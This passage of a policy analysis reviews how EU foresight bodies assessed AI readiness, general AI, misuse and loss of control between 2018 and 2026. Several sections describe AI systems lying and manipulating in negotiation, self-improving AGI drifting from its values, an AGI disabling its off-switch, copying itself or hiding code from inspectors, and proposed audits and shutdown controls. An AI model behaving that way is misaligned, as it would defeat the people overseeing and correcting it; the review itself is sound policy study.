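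The paper then reviews earlier progress. In the 1980s researchers built programs that answered typed questions about a single subject, such as tourist information, but these never got beyond successful demonstrations. Google introduced voice search in 2002, and in 2011 IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and Siri appeared on the iPhone. A chart with curves for 2000, 2010 and 2020 shows the frontier moving to the right. The paper adds that the third level might rise quickly because companies were investing so much.

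This is closer to a warning about general capability than anything in the ESPAS reports of 2015 and 2019. The chart identifies a missing ability, estimates how far away it is and gives a reason why that might change. An official who had seen the same chart every six months would have easily recognised a move from 2 to 5 at the third level as news.

The scores depended on judgement, though. The authors read the scientific and commercial literature, rated each technology at the level its best developer had reached, and asked 16 specialists to comment. They called the panel independent, but ten of its members worked at the Universitat Politècnica de València, like Hernández-Orallo, and four at the Commission, like the other two authors. Such a panel can catch technical errors but is less likely to challenge assumptions that colleagues share. The authors recommended a larger group and a formal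 procedure for combining opinions.

### Why AI Watch set AGI aside

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues made generality half of their method, but they warned that projects demanding too much of it may end up aiming at some "vague understanding" of AGI, or using "dubious terms" such as human-level machine intelligence, which nobody can evaluate properly.

They had a point, because "human-level" isn't a single level of ability. People are good at some tasks and bad at others, and a machine's strengths may be quite different. A chess program is far above human level at one task. A modern language model may write a sound legal argument and then miscount the letters in a word. Anyone who asks when AI will reach human level has to say which tasks count and how many a machine must master. Many writers on the subject don't specify either.

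AGI can be important even if its boundary is vague, just as governments plan pensions although "old age" is vague. The chart could have included a further level for a system that learns most new office jobs from a short briefing, with a readiness of 1 to be checked again two years later. Instead, it ends at a third level well short of that, so no assistant could have reached AGI on it. The paper states that even the most advanced assistant would not be expected to reason in complex ways or make sophisticated decisions, which it left to other technologies.

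The paper also noted that EU funding rules discouraged generality. Many calls for research proposals required a particular readiness level. A team that must reach level 7 within three years has good reason to choose a convenient field and tune its system to that field, even if the result works nowhere else. The EU was therefore paying many researchers to do narrow work that would reveal little about how close general AI was.

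The 2020 report gives reasons for rejecting AGI as a useful term for measurement, so it is classed as "assessed with reasons". The assessment is narrow and does not cover whether such machines might be built or what they might do.

One readiness chart covers negotiation agents, programs that trade or bargain on someone's behalf, and includes abilities that matter for loss of control. At the top level, such agents would face changing goals, hostile rivals and human beings, and would benefit from "persuasion, alliance-building, decoys, lying, manipulation". They would also have to model what others believe and want. The paper scored this at 1 to 3 and expected a long wait for much higher readiness. It treated deception as a mark of progress, as it is in a poker program. A system that had learned to lie would therefore appear on the chart only as a more advanced product, though a safety researcher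 would want to know about it early.

### The second edition, six months before ChatGPT

In May 2022, AI Watch published an update, *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022). It added a chart for large language models and related systems that also handle images or sound. Across the chart's three levels, readiness was high for language tasks, 3 to 5 for tasks that involve other kinds of input, and 1 to 3 for reasoning with common sense.

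They described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as able to answer questions, write essays, summarise texts, translate and write computer code, almost as a person would. They also reported that researchers were applying the same type of network, the transformer, to images, speech, tables, protein sequences and organic molecules. This matches one of the milestones that the White House had collected in 2016, a single method replacing several. The models' skill at tasks they had not been specifically trained for resembles another of those milestones, transfer learning. If the JRC had adopted the milestones along with the forecast of "several decades", it would have had good reason to reconsider that forecast by 2022.

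The update listed these models among the technologies with flatter and more promising curves, which put them closer to general-purpose use. But the chart for virtual assistants hardly changed from 2020. The scores were still 9, 7 to 9, and 1 to 3, and much of the text was the same.

ChatGPT was released to the public that November, within months of the update's score of 1 to 3. That score placed the technology between an idea and a proof of concept. ChatGPT had millions of users and could hold a written conversation on almost any subject, which was a large part of what the third level required. It did not meet the whole description, since it couldn't hear a pause or act on its own initiative.

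Both editions note that a large company can take a new technique from early research to a working product in less than a year, as Google did when it put the language model BERT into its search engine. A low score is therefore reassuring only briefly. Software at level 2 may be a year from release, whereas a rocket engine at the same level is many years from launch.

Translation is a similar case. In 2022 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues called high-quality automatic translation in every field a "utopia" for the short or medium term and scored it at 1, because machines could not interpret context, metaphor or humour. Language models soon became much better at all three as a side effect of general training. The report had charted translation and language models separately, a few pages apart.

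The update has a short section on risks, although it places risk analysis beyond the scope of the study. It lists privacy violations, discrimination, accidents and political manipulation as the most visible problems, but gives more weight to disasters that nobody had yet experienced, such as a medical algorithm going wrong or an enemy feeding false information to a military system. The section deals mainly with how risks could slow a product's progress to maturity. That is a sensible worry for a company, but a government needs to pay at least as much attention to the opposite danger, that a product matures too fast for anyone to make it safe.

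### From benchmarks to jobs

Another group at the JRC connected AI research to the labour market. *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC* (Nativi, Anastasakis and colleagues, 2020) summarises an internal workshop held in July 2019, which included a presentation on the occupational impact of AI. The full study, led by the economist Songül Tolan, appeared in a scientific journal in 2021.

To avoid guessing which jobs a machine could do, Tolan's team linked 59 kinds of work task to 14 cognitive abilities, such as planning, comprehension and understanding other people's minds. They then linked those abilities to 328 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. For example, a nurse's job may depend heavily on both comprehension and understanding other people. If many researchers are working on tests of comprehension and few on tests of social understanding, the nurse is exposed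 to AI mostly through comprehension.

The abilities in the middle make this method relevant to AGI. The estimates that the EPSC compared in 2018 started from occupations or tasks, and experts judged which of them machines could take over. Tolan's method starts from what AI research is working on, and an ability such as planning matters in almost every job. A chart of all 14 abilities over time could have shown AI becoming more general. One finding already pointed that way, as some occupations that earlier waves of automation had largely spared were now relatively exposed.

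The main limitation is that the team measured how much research activity each benchmark attracted, not how well machines performed on it. They did this because scores on different tests aren't comparable. A rise from 70 to 80 per cent may be trivial on one test and a breakthrough on another. But researchers may work for years on a problem without solving it, and they tend to move on once they have solved it, so activity can fall just as the machines become competent.

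### HUMAINT and the rest of the JRC's work on AI

Tolan, Gómez and Martínez-Plumed all belonged to HUMAINT, a JRC project on how AI affects people. Gomez Gutierrez, Charisi and colleagues (2021) write in *HUMAINT* that the project aimed to improve scientific understanding of AI's impact on human behaviour. They write that AI can help people interpret data but may also influence how people think and decide. The project combined behavioural experiments with machine learning and statistics, and published its data and code so that others could check the results.

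HUMAINT held its first workshop in Barcelona in March 2018. Experts from several disciplines, including Hernández-Orallo, who later co-wrote the readiness reports, set out research challenges on human and machine intelligence, on how algorithms may affect people's mental abilities and decisions, and on the evaluation and regulation of AI. The project's focus on human behaviour suited questions such as whether children learn differently from a robot, or whether judges rely too much on a program's advice. It was less suited to loss of control, which depends at least as much on the machine's behaviour.

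The same few people worked on several of these projects. Gómez and Tolan contributed to the 2018 review, Gómez and Martínez-Plumed wrote the readiness reports, and all three worked on the jobs study. This gave the JRC continuity and expertise in evaluation, which most government bodies lacked. It also means that the readiness reports, the jobs study and HUMAINT are not independent views of AI's future.

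The programme of the 2019 workshop shows what else the JRC was working on. Its 25 five-minute research presentations covered satellite maps of settlements, checks on farm payments, chemical safety, loan defaults, algorithms in criminal justice and the risk of armed conflict. None of the titles refers to AGI or loss of control, and the closest is a talk on how attackers can fool AI systems. Most of the speakers were using AI as a tool in their own field, which gave them little reason to ask where the technology as a whole was going.

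In the workshop report, Nativi and colleagues describe climate change as "an existential threat to Europe and the world", the official language of the Green Deal. As in the ESPAS report of the same year, it was easy to name an extreme danger that EU policy had already named.

### Could measurement have shown AGI approaching?

The JRC's tools were better suited to detecting a general AI system than any trend report or scenario was. They recorded what systems could do, separated narrow success from general success, and could be repeated. Three features of their design still made them likely to miss a general system until it was on the market.

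The technologies had no common scale of generality. Each had its own levels, so the third level for assistants was not comparable to the third level for cleaning robots. AGI would show up as many curves rising together for the same underlying reason. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues printed all their charts side by side, but a reader could not add them up. Tolan's 14 abilities offered a common scale, and combining the two methods would have been a natural next step.

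Readiness was also the wrong measure for some purposes. It tracks a technology's progress towards customers, but an AI system can be dangerous without any. A program that escaped from a laboratory's computers during a test might still have been rated in the lower half of the scale. Employers and investors need to know when a product will arrive, but a safety official needs to know when a developer first has a system capable of causing harm, which may be much earlier.

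Finally, AI Watch relied on published literature. Its objectives for 2022 included monitoring AI's capacities through reports, "not direct testing of AI technology". This took few resources and covered a wide range of research. But the most advanced companies decide what to publish, and reviewers who have never used a system find it hard to judge claims about it. Spending a few weeks giving GPT-3 unfamiliar tasks might have taught the JRC more about general capability than another survey of papers.

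The paper on readiness levels acknowledged much of this. It proposed linking the levels to benchmark results through a shared database, but recognised that a single score can mislead. A face-recognition program that scores 70 per cent may fail on all the blurred pictures and none of the clear ones, which would make it reliable for clear pictures but useless as a general product. The paper suggested that a system should score around 99 per cent before it earned a level. It also admitted that people were still "terribly bad" at predicting what AI would be able to do, even in the short term. That is more honest than the forecast in the 2018 review, and it supports a different policy. If nobody can predict when AI will gain an ability, it is sensible to measure often and decide in advance which results would call for action.

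### General-purpose models since 2022

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has since made generality a legal matter, with special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission may also consider how many tasks a model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones and how much autonomy it has.

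Like the number of connected devices in ESPAS's trend reports, the threshold is appealing because operations are easy to count. It also has the same weakness, since a fixed number gradually loses its connection with what a model can do as better methods let developers get more ability out of the same amount of computing. The other criteria relate more directly to a model's abilities, but someone has to measure them, and the JRC's experience with generality and benchmarks is most useful for that work. In 2025 the JRC published studies on how to classify general-purpose models and on what safety benchmarks can reveal about systemic risk.

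The Joint Research Centre's June 2025 outlook report on generative AI is closer in form to the 2018 review. It covers technology, the economy, society and law, and puts misinformation, bias, disruption at work and threats to privacy first among the challenges. These are real problems, and most were already in the 2018 review. The work for the AI Act has to go further, because a regulator who misjudges a model's abilities may exempt its developer from safety duties that the law was meant to impose.

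## Threat assessments: did anyone consider catastrophic misuse?

A threat assessment estimates how much harm an attacker could do. From 2018 onwards, EU authors often discussed how people might misuse AI, but most of the harms they described were ordinary in scale, such as fraud, disinformation and hacked networks. When they described larger harms, they usually meant war, as the EPSC did when it warned of AI used in bad faith. The security passages of the main documents from before 2023 do not link AI to biological or chemical weapons.

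A cyberattack that closes one hospital for a day is ordinary misuse, while one that left half of Europe without electricity for a month in winter would be catastrophic. The word "cyberattacks" covers both, so it matters whether a report explains how the harm could become catastrophic.

### The JRC's cybersecurity chapter

In the JRC's 2018 review, Craglia and colleagues expected AI to help both sides in cybersecurity. Defenders would use it to spot intruders and search large amounts of digital evidence, while criminals would use it for "faster and smarter" attacks. The chapter names these misuses:

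- more numerous and more extensive cyberattacks, which are also harder to trace to a culprit
- automated social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information
- manipulation through social media and propaganda
- believable fake news and reports
- attacks on computer-controlled machines such as self-driving vehicles
- autonomous weapons

Most of these are ordinary misuse. The last two could kill many people, but Craglia and colleagues gave each only a few words and didn't indicate its scale. "Attacks on vehicles", for example, could mean crashing one self-driving car to murder someone, or causing a catastrophe by crashing every car of the same model on the same afternoon. Catastrophic misuse therefore counts as "mentioned" at most.

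Craglia and colleagues gave much more space to attacks on AI systems themselves. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and an auditor can check them for mistakes. A machine-learning system derives its rules from data, and an attacker may tamper with that data or give the finished system misleading input. They saw such attacks as the most immediate danger to computer-controlled machines and infrastructure. They wanted security audits and certificates to cover these new weaknesses, and acknowledged that more robust systems usually perform less well.

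Craglia and colleagues could have extended this reasoning to catastrophic misuse. If thousands of hospitals or power stations rely on the same model, they share its weaknesses, and one attack may work on all of them. The researchers did not make this argument, perhaps because few vital services depended on machine learning in 2018.

### What the JRC took from Brundage and colleagues

In its list of misuses, the JRC credits *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors from universities, companies and civil society published in February 2018. They considered only deliberate attacks using technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

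Brundage and colleagues argued that AI can replace some of the skilled people and time that many attacks need. Attacks then become cheaper, so more people can carry them out, more often and against more targets. AI may also make possible some attacks that no human team could manage, and attacks may become more effective, more precisely aimed and harder to trace. They applied this reasoning to digital security, physical security and politics.

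The point about skill matters most for catastrophic misuse. A small group that wants to kill thousands of people usually lacks the expertise, and recruiting experts is slow and risks exposure. Software that supplied the expertise would remove one of the main obstacles. Brundage and colleagues didn't extend the argument to mass killing in their scenarios, one of which ends with the assassination of a single politician, but a reader could easily have done so.

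Craglia and colleagues reused many of the examples, including the difficulty of tracing attackers. They also agreed that AI is "dual use", meaning that the same tool can serve good or bad purposes, and that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. They left out the argument about cost and skill, so they listed possible harms without giving the reason to expect more of them, or worse ones.

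The two reports also differed on secrecy. Brundage and colleagues wanted researchers to explore limits on openness, such as assessing the risks of a result before publishing it or giving outsiders access to a system only through a central provider. Craglia and colleagues replied that the danger "does not necessarily require restricting research" and asked for more public research on attacks, because defenders need to understand the threats they face.

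That is a good argument in cybersecurity, where a company that learns of a flaw can often repair it within days. It works less well in biology, because publishing a way to make a virus more dangerous helps an attacker at once, while a vaccine takes months at best. The JRC's answer suited the chapter it appeared in, but officials would have been wrong to apply it to every kind of misuse.

### Autonomous weapons

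In a November 2018 brief for the EU Institute for Security Studies, *What implications for EU security and defence?*, Fiott and Lindstrom warned that an AI-enabled weapon without human oversight might attack indiscriminately if an enemy compromised it. They also named proliferation and misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, as risks.

The warning about compromised weapons describes a route to large-scale harm that isn't on the JRC's list, since an attacker who takes over an army's weapons doesn't need to build any. But Fiott and Lindstrom didn't indicate how many weapons one intruder might control, which determines whether the result would be a terrible incident or a catastrophe. They wrote only a sentence or two about non-state actors and didn't identify the groups or the weapons.

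Most of the brief is about the benefits of AI for EU missions. The EU Satellite Centre already used it to detect ships automatically. Fiott and Lindstrom suggested that EU troops keeping two armies apart could use autonomous systems for rescue and evacuation, with no person in the loop, and perhaps "loitering munitions", which circle over an area before they strike. They expected human operators to remain in control for the time being because AI was still immature, so this assurance weakens as the technology improves.

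In a chart of the branches of AI, Fiott and Lindstrom defined superintelligence as AI that "fully surpasses human control and cognitive intelligence". Loss of control is part of that definition, but the brief doesn't discuss how to prevent it. They did say that if AI systems acted beyond the limits people had set, it might be unclear who was accountable and a conflict could get worse.

Unlike most of the dangers on the JRC's list, autonomous weapons got a policy response. In September 2018 the European Parliament called for "meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapon systems", and governments were already discussing the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. Diplomats could address the problem in treaty talks because states buy and use these weapons, but a treaty would do much less about a terrorist group with a modified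 commercial drone.

In the 2019 ESPAS report, Gaub wrote that future wars might involve unmanned aircraft and "killer robots", but that other threats were more pressing. Gaub saw the "real danger" in attacks that Europeans might not recognise as attacks, such as infiltration, political manipulation and cyberattacks. In Gaub's view, people who predict wars tend to overestimate new technology and underestimate simple weapons.

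This was a reasonable ranking of what Europe was likely to face in the next few years, but it didn't rank the worst that could happen. In the report's own scenario of inaction, robots kill indiscriminately by 2030. The war in Ukraine has since supported both halves of Gaub's general view and cast doubt on the ranking, because unmanned aircraft, most of them cheap and simple, have killed very large numbers of people.

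### Terrorists, counted by the thousand

Gaub's next section, on terrorism, does not mention AI. Gaub estimates the threat from the number of potential attackers: more than 1,500 convicted terrorists due for release around 2022, and between 50,000 and 100,000 people the authorities were monitoring as possible radicals. The only technology in the section is the internet, which terrorists use to recruit and to share money and knowledge.

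Counting people makes sense if each attacker can do only limited harm. This is true of most terrorism, since a person with a knife or a van can kill dozens at most. If AI gave a few people the abilities of a state laboratory, the number of radicals would be a poor measure of the threat, and a group of five could be more dangerous than a movement of 50,000. The argument about skill that the JRC had left out four months earlier implied this.

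### How a horizon scan works

A threat assessment usually starts from dangers its writers already know, while a horizon scan is supposed to find the others. Scanners collect weak signals, such as an odd news story, a new patent or an unexpected experiment. They then group signals that seem to point to the same development and rate each group, often by how new it is and how much it could matter.

Scanning can miss a danger at any step. Scanners may read the wrong sources, or group a signal about weapons with signals about medicine. Ratings depend on who gives them, so an idea that scanners find may still be dropped if most raters think it too strange.

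JRC staff were scanning for new technologies well before 2023, partly by computer. *Weak signals in Science and Technologies*, a JRC report from 2019, used text-mining software to find topics that were growing quickly in scientific papers. This is an efficient way to notice a new technology, but scientists rarely write papers about how to misuse their own work. A surge of papers on designing molecules with AI would look like progress in medicine, and the potential for misuse could be missed.

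### "Risks on the horizon"

The Joint Research Centre's *Risks on the Horizon* (2024) shows the whole process, from signals to ratings. The Centre described it as a way to use signals from its regular scanning to find risks that need policymakers' attention. It was a pilot study, so some flaws are to be expected.

The team turned the signals into ten short news stories from imagined futures. In workshops, more than 60 participants then drew "futures wheels", working outwards from each story to a first effect, a second effect, and then a risk or an opportunity. Contributors came from the EU's civil protection network, a consultancy, an Italian university and the JRC. The team sorted the results into 40 risks in ten clusters.

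Next, 92 people rated the risks in a Delphi survey, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing those of others. They rated scope on five levels, from one person to almost all future generations ("pan-generational"), and severity as imperceptible, endurable or crushing. Each risk's final rating was the most common answer. The framework comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for a book about superintelligence. A risk counted as globally catastrophic if its scope was at least global and its severity at least endurable, and as existential if it was pan-generational and crushing.

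| Risk | Most common scope | Most common severity | The JRC's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental degradation | Pan-generational (68%) | Crushing (80%) | Existential |
| Loss of power by humans | Pan-generational (53%) | Crushing (50%) | Existential |
| Environmental disasters | Trans-generational (48%) | Crushing (79%) | Existential |
| Armed conflicts | Trans-generational (42%) | Crushing (71%) | Globally catastrophic |
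| Terrorism | Global (53%) | Endurable (58%) | Globally catastrophic |
| Financial bubbles | Global (77%) | Endurable (82%) | Globally catastrophic |

Environmental disasters don't meet the JRC's own test for an existential risk. Only 25 per cent of participants called them pan-generational, while the largest group chose "trans-generational", meaning several generations. They belong in the same category as armed conflicts under that test.

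The middle category, "globally catastrophic", is too broad to be of much use. It covers any harm that is global and endurable, so it contains 29 of the 40 risks, including price-fixing by cartels, a house-price bubble and a world war. The JRC acknowledged that the category was broad and that the risks in it differed in seriousness, but officials who want to know which risks could kill millions of people still have to read the percentages.

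The survey's modest rating for terrorism has the same weakness as Gaub's section. Participants said that terrorism kills far fewer people than common problems such as disease, and that the public overestimates the threat. The record supports them, but the survey had no separate entry for terrorism with advanced technology.

### Did "loss of power by humans" mean AI?

It would be mostly wrong to read the table as the Joint Research Centre (JRC) declaring AI an existential risk. "Loss of power by humans" belongs to a cluster called "end of dominance of humans", which covers legal rights for animals and ecosystems first and AI second. The JRC wrote that if AI "surpasses human capabilities it could shift power dynamics". It named several threats: loss of control, the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons, manipulation, discrimination and effects on jobs.

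The futures wheels focus mainly on the animals. The JRC gives five examples of developments that could lead to this cluster: virtual democracy, better rights for animals, more available information, stronger protection of habitats and a research focus on green technology. None of them is more capable AI. The JRC links the loss of power directly to animal rights, because political representation for non-humans would leave people with a smaller share of power. AI appears in the analysis mostly as a source of bias in decisions.

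The 92 participants may therefore have rated quite different things, since some may have pictured a parliament with seats for rivers and others a superintelligence. About half of them thought a loss of human power would be crushing and would last for almost all generations, but the result doesn't show how many thought AI would cause it. The survey also had no question about how likely any of the risks was.

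Their comments on AI reveal more than the percentages. Some thought people could manage the risk because "machines could be deactivated". By including this reason, the study does more than mention loss of control. But the reason assumes that someone could still switch off a system after it had copied itself elsewhere or after hospitals and power grids had come to depend on it, which people worried about AI dispute.

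Participants could also suggest missing risks. Most suggestions were more specific versions of risks already on the list, and the JRC counted only three as new: aliens, a shift in cultural values and the loss of cultural heritage. Catastrophic misuse of AI may have been among the more specific suggestions. If so, it doesn't appear separately because it was grouped under a broader heading.

### Biological and chemical weapons

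A pathogen could kill far more people than a hacked car or a fake video, so whether EU authors linked AI to biological or chemical weapons is a good test of whether they considered catastrophic misuse. They seem not to have made that link in any of their well-known foresight papers before 2023. Craglia and colleagues didn't mention biological or chemical weapons in their cybersecurity chapter, and neither did Fiott and Lindstrom. Gaub's pages on war mention nuclear powers but no pathogens or poisons. Specialists doing EU-funded research on arms control may well have made the connection, but it doesn't appear in these papers.

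The European Defence Agency, which helps member states develop their armed forces, commissioned stories about the world after 2040. One story in its *Welcome to The Futures* (2021) is subtitled "Artificial intelligence understood by humans as God", which suggests that people worship AI rather than attack one another with it. In November 2022, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, put "AI abuse" tenth in its list of ten threats for 2030. Its 2024 review of those threats reported that AI could create weaknesses for malicious actors to exploit.

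In March 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that a program for designing medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules. A proposed molecule is a long way from a weapon, because someone still has to make it and use it, but EU authors now had a published example of how AI could be misused. Two months later, AI Watch reported that researchers were applying the networks behind language models to proteins and organic molecules, and treated this as technical progress.

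The division of labour probably explains part of the gap. The JRC's review covered the misuse of AI in its cybersecurity chapter, which was written by people who knew about networks and malicious software. Experts on epidemics worked elsewhere and had little reason to read it. When a danger combines two fields, it can easily happen that nobody in either field writes about it, which is why a scan across all fields should have been able to help.

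### ESPAS on AI, quantum computing and cybersecurity

ESPAS's *Artificial intelligence, quantum and cybersecurity by 2040* has a very different tone. ESPAS lists the paper without a date, but its contents place it in late 2025. It cites EU strategies from October 2025 and calls the European Democracy Shield, which the Commission presented in mid-November, "forthcoming". The paper was online by March 2026. Officials from the Commission, the Parliament and the Court of Auditors prepared it with outside experts, and also queried AI models that the JRC runs.

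ESPAS had assured readers that robots would not dominate humans. Six years later, it described loss of control as an "existential" risk for humanity once AI exceeds the abilities of the brightest people. It added that superintelligence is not inevitable, but that rules adopted after it arrives may come too late. It also recommended, vaguely, that governments cooperate to explore the dangers.

The paper is less bold about misuse. It divides AI-related security threats into attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI, much as the JRC did in 2018. The second group includes personalised fraud, fake identities, automated searches for weak points in computer systems, and AI tools that criminals run on their own machines to avoid detection. ESPAS expected these attacks to become larger, faster and more sophisticated. It also expected more attacks on vital infrastructure, and warned that the consequences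 could be serious as AI does more of the work in energy grids and health services. This is close to a warning about catastrophic misuse, but ESPAS didn't describe how bad such an attack could be or which systems would be hardest to restore.

Biological and chemical weapons are still missing. ESPAS cites the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which has a section on them, but only for other points, such as how much more AI companies know about their systems than governments do.

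The omission affects the paper's advice on open models, which anyone can download and modify. ESPAS suggested that Europe could catch up with smaller models based on open-source technology. It recognised that criminals might use them too, and asked for "appropriate safeguards" without naming any. The risk may be worth taking for fraud, because banks and police can limit the damage. It looks much harder to justify if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, since users can often remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

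In 2018, the JRC thought AI would assist human cybersecurity experts and not replace them "anytime soon". ESPAS later expected autonomous agents to do much of that work, watching for threats, repairing weak points and responding to attacks in real time. Criminals' own AI tools had already appeared by 2025.

The paper is more specific about quantum computers, which ESPAS expected to break the encryption that conventional systems rely on. Attackers can already collect encrypted data and wait until they can read it. ESPAS therefore urged Europe to move quickly to encryption that resists quantum computers and suggested setting timelines for the change.

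## Expert papers that took AGI seriously, and the Commission's later shift

Between 2018 and 2023, experts discussed AGI in at least four papers for the Commission and the European Parliament. They explained how a machine might lose its designers' values, why developers might cut corners on safety, and what a treaty could require. The foresight bodies could have covered all of this at the time. EU law later addressed some of these dangers without using the term AGI. In May 2025, Commission President von der Leyen said she expected AI to approach human reasoning within a year.

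### The expert group's fifth concern

The Commission promised ethics guidelines in its April 2018 strategy and in June appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) to write them. The group had 52 members from universities, business and civil society, according to CLEPA's *High-level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence’s Ethics Guidelines available*, a notice from the car-parts industry.

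The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) list among the group's members Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risks, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, and Virginia Dignum, who had taken part in the EPSC's hearing on AI. Emilia Gómez attended for the JRC. The foresight bodies therefore had contact with people who took AGI seriously. When someone asked how to deal with AI's progress over time, Commission officials replied that the group should examine both short and long time scales. They also warned that the ethical framework must not be "overambitious or theoretical".

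AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of 18 December 2018 listed five critical concerns. Four were about technology that existed or was in development: identification without consent, AI systems that pass as human, citizen scoring, and autonomous weapons. The fifth, "potential longer-term concerns", covered conscious machines, machines that make their own moral judgements, and AGI that improves itself without supervision.

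The group explained the danger of self-improving AGI in a footnote. Such a system could develop a more powerful successor, which could develop another. Even if the designers had carefully built in human values, nothing would ensure that each redesign would preserve those values. For example, a system told to shorten hospital waiting lists might pass on the target to its successor but not the rule against turning patients away.

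The group thought these developments seemed to lie in "the very distant future" and might be very unlikely. But because they could do great harm, it recommended spending money to reduce the uncertainty and said that research on self-improving AGI should follow safety conditions. This counts as a reasoned assessment and comes close to a policy response. The JRC had published its two sentences on general AI only two weeks earlier.

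The members could not agree on how worrying any of the five concerns was, and they called the discussion of the fifth "highly controversial". *EHF comments on EU ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence*, an outside response from the European Humanist Federation, named the first four concerns and left out the fifth, a sign of how little support the fifth had. The federation also hoped that members with economic interests would not weaken the guidelines.

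According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the draft attracted more than 500 comments. The final version of 8 April 2019 kept the longer-term concerns but no longer named AGI in the main text. It dropped the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its values and moved the examples to a footnote, which added that many people considered them unrealistic. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) describes the whole framework as more streamlined than the draft's, so some of these changes may have been ordinary editing.

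The final guidelines recommended regularly assessing long-term concerns rather than spending on research. Their explanation of the danger was weaker than the draft's, but their advice was perhaps better, because regular assessments would have shown when the "very distant future" was getting closer. A year later, the JRC's AI Watch team, which was well placed to carry out such assessments, set AGI aside as too vague to evaluate.

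### Races and rumours

Two papers from 2021 were more concerned with what people might do to get AGI first. *Humans and societies in the age of artificial intelligence* (Šucha and Gammel, 2021) was written for the Commission's education and culture department. Vladimír Šucha had previously been director general of the JRC, according to Social Europe. The European Office of Cyprus (2021) noted that most discussion of AI covered only short- and medium-term effects, while the paper looked further ahead.

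GoodAI, an AGI company that contributed to the report, quotes the report's argument about a race. Many people believe that the first developer to build AGI will win everything, because the breakthrough would speed up all further research. Developers therefore have an immense motivation to be first, and "there is a genuine risk that safety measures might be bypassed". The 2018 EPSC note and the 2019 ESPAS report had also described a race, but their concern was that Europe would lose it, whereas Šucha and Gammel saw that it could be dangerous whoever won.

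The report recommended that policymakers follow new technologies more closely, with help from scientists who specialise in regulation, and draft rules while the technologies are still in development. It called for this across the EU at least, and ideally worldwide. None of its ten main takeaways is about AGI, so an official who read only those would not have learned about the race. The takeaways cover subjects such as privacy, inequality, mental health and education.

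GoodAI called the report one of the Commission's first documents to think about AI in the long term. The company had helped to write it, and a developer of AGI benefits when governments believe that AGI is possible. But GoodAI had also run a competition for ideas on how to avoid a dangerous race, which suggests that it wanted more than publicity.

The report led to a European Parliament roundtable on 29 September 2021. *All-encompassing transformation, creative AI and superhumans* (Papunen, 2021) quotes the keynote speaker, MEP Eva Kaili, as saying that "this transformation is changing everything", a claim so broad that it is hard to base a policy on it.

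The Parliament's special committee on AI in a digital age had asked for a separate study of AI and international power, *Artificial Intelligence diplomacy* (Franke, 2021). The study listed AGI as one of six ways AI might change the balance of power. The other five were rivalry between the United States and China, authoritarian control, AI nationalism, the growing power of companies, and military uses.

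Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argued that AGI should not be dismissed as science fiction, however unlikely it sounded. She cited the 2016 survey of AI researchers and another survey in which experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome for humanity at about one in three.

Like AI HLEG, Franke was concerned about values, but in her examples the system does what it was told. An AGI told to solve climate change might kill everyone, because that would end human emissions. This is loss of control without malice, the part of Hawking's warning that the EPSC had left out. Franke also wrote that if one state or company had an AGI it could control, it would gain so much power that others might be unable to restrain it.

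Her most original argument holds even if nobody ever builds AGI. A government that believed a rival was close to building it might attack first to prevent the rival from gaining such power, even if the belief rested on a rumour. This gives a foresight unit a reason to study AGI even if its members think AGI is impossible, as long as they accept that some governments think otherwise.

Franke's definition of AGI is a weak point. She first describes AGI as able to learn any intellectual task a person can, then gives it "superhuman powers", such as reading the stock market perfectly. She explains in a note that a computer usually exceeds people once it masters a skill. That is true of chess, but a machine could match an average office worker at most tasks for years without being able to dominate the world economy.

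Franke's main recommendations included a European Security Commission on AI, a European research centre, close cooperation with the United States, and national strategies for military AI. None was specific to AGI, although the security commission could have studied it. Two months earlier, the Commission had proposed a law on AI that excluded military uses, so the proposal did not cover much of what worried her.

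### A treaty before the machine

The most ambitious proposals came in February 2023, in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (Glenn, 2023), a paper for the Commission's planning of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Jerome Glenn represented the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers. He distinguished AGI from general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, which could already do many tasks but fell well short of human reasoning, and from superintelligence, which would set its own goals without people's knowledge or understanding.

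Glenn thought people could influence a superintelligence only through the "initial conditions" of the AGI it grew out of. He suggested many such conditions, including continuous auditing, because an AGI could rewrite its own code between annual inspections. He also said it should shut down automatically if it fails the audit, be unable to disable its off-switch, copy itself only under human supervision, and keep records that let investigators reconstruct its decisions.

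One item on the list is the question of how developers could build an AGI that is more intelligent than people but no more powerful. This is most of the problem of controlling AGI, yet it appears between an off-switch and a rule about software approval as if it were a similar requirement. Glenn also asks whether an AGI could hide its new code from inspectors, but gives no answer.

The paper describes three possible futures, which would have been useful in the JRC's exercise on 2040. In one, governments agree on a treaty and use an AGI to help supervise other AGIs. In another, people merge with AI through brain implants. In the third, countries, companies and criminals build competing AGIs under a treaty that nobody can enforce, and a superintelligence emerges from their interactions without anyone noticing.

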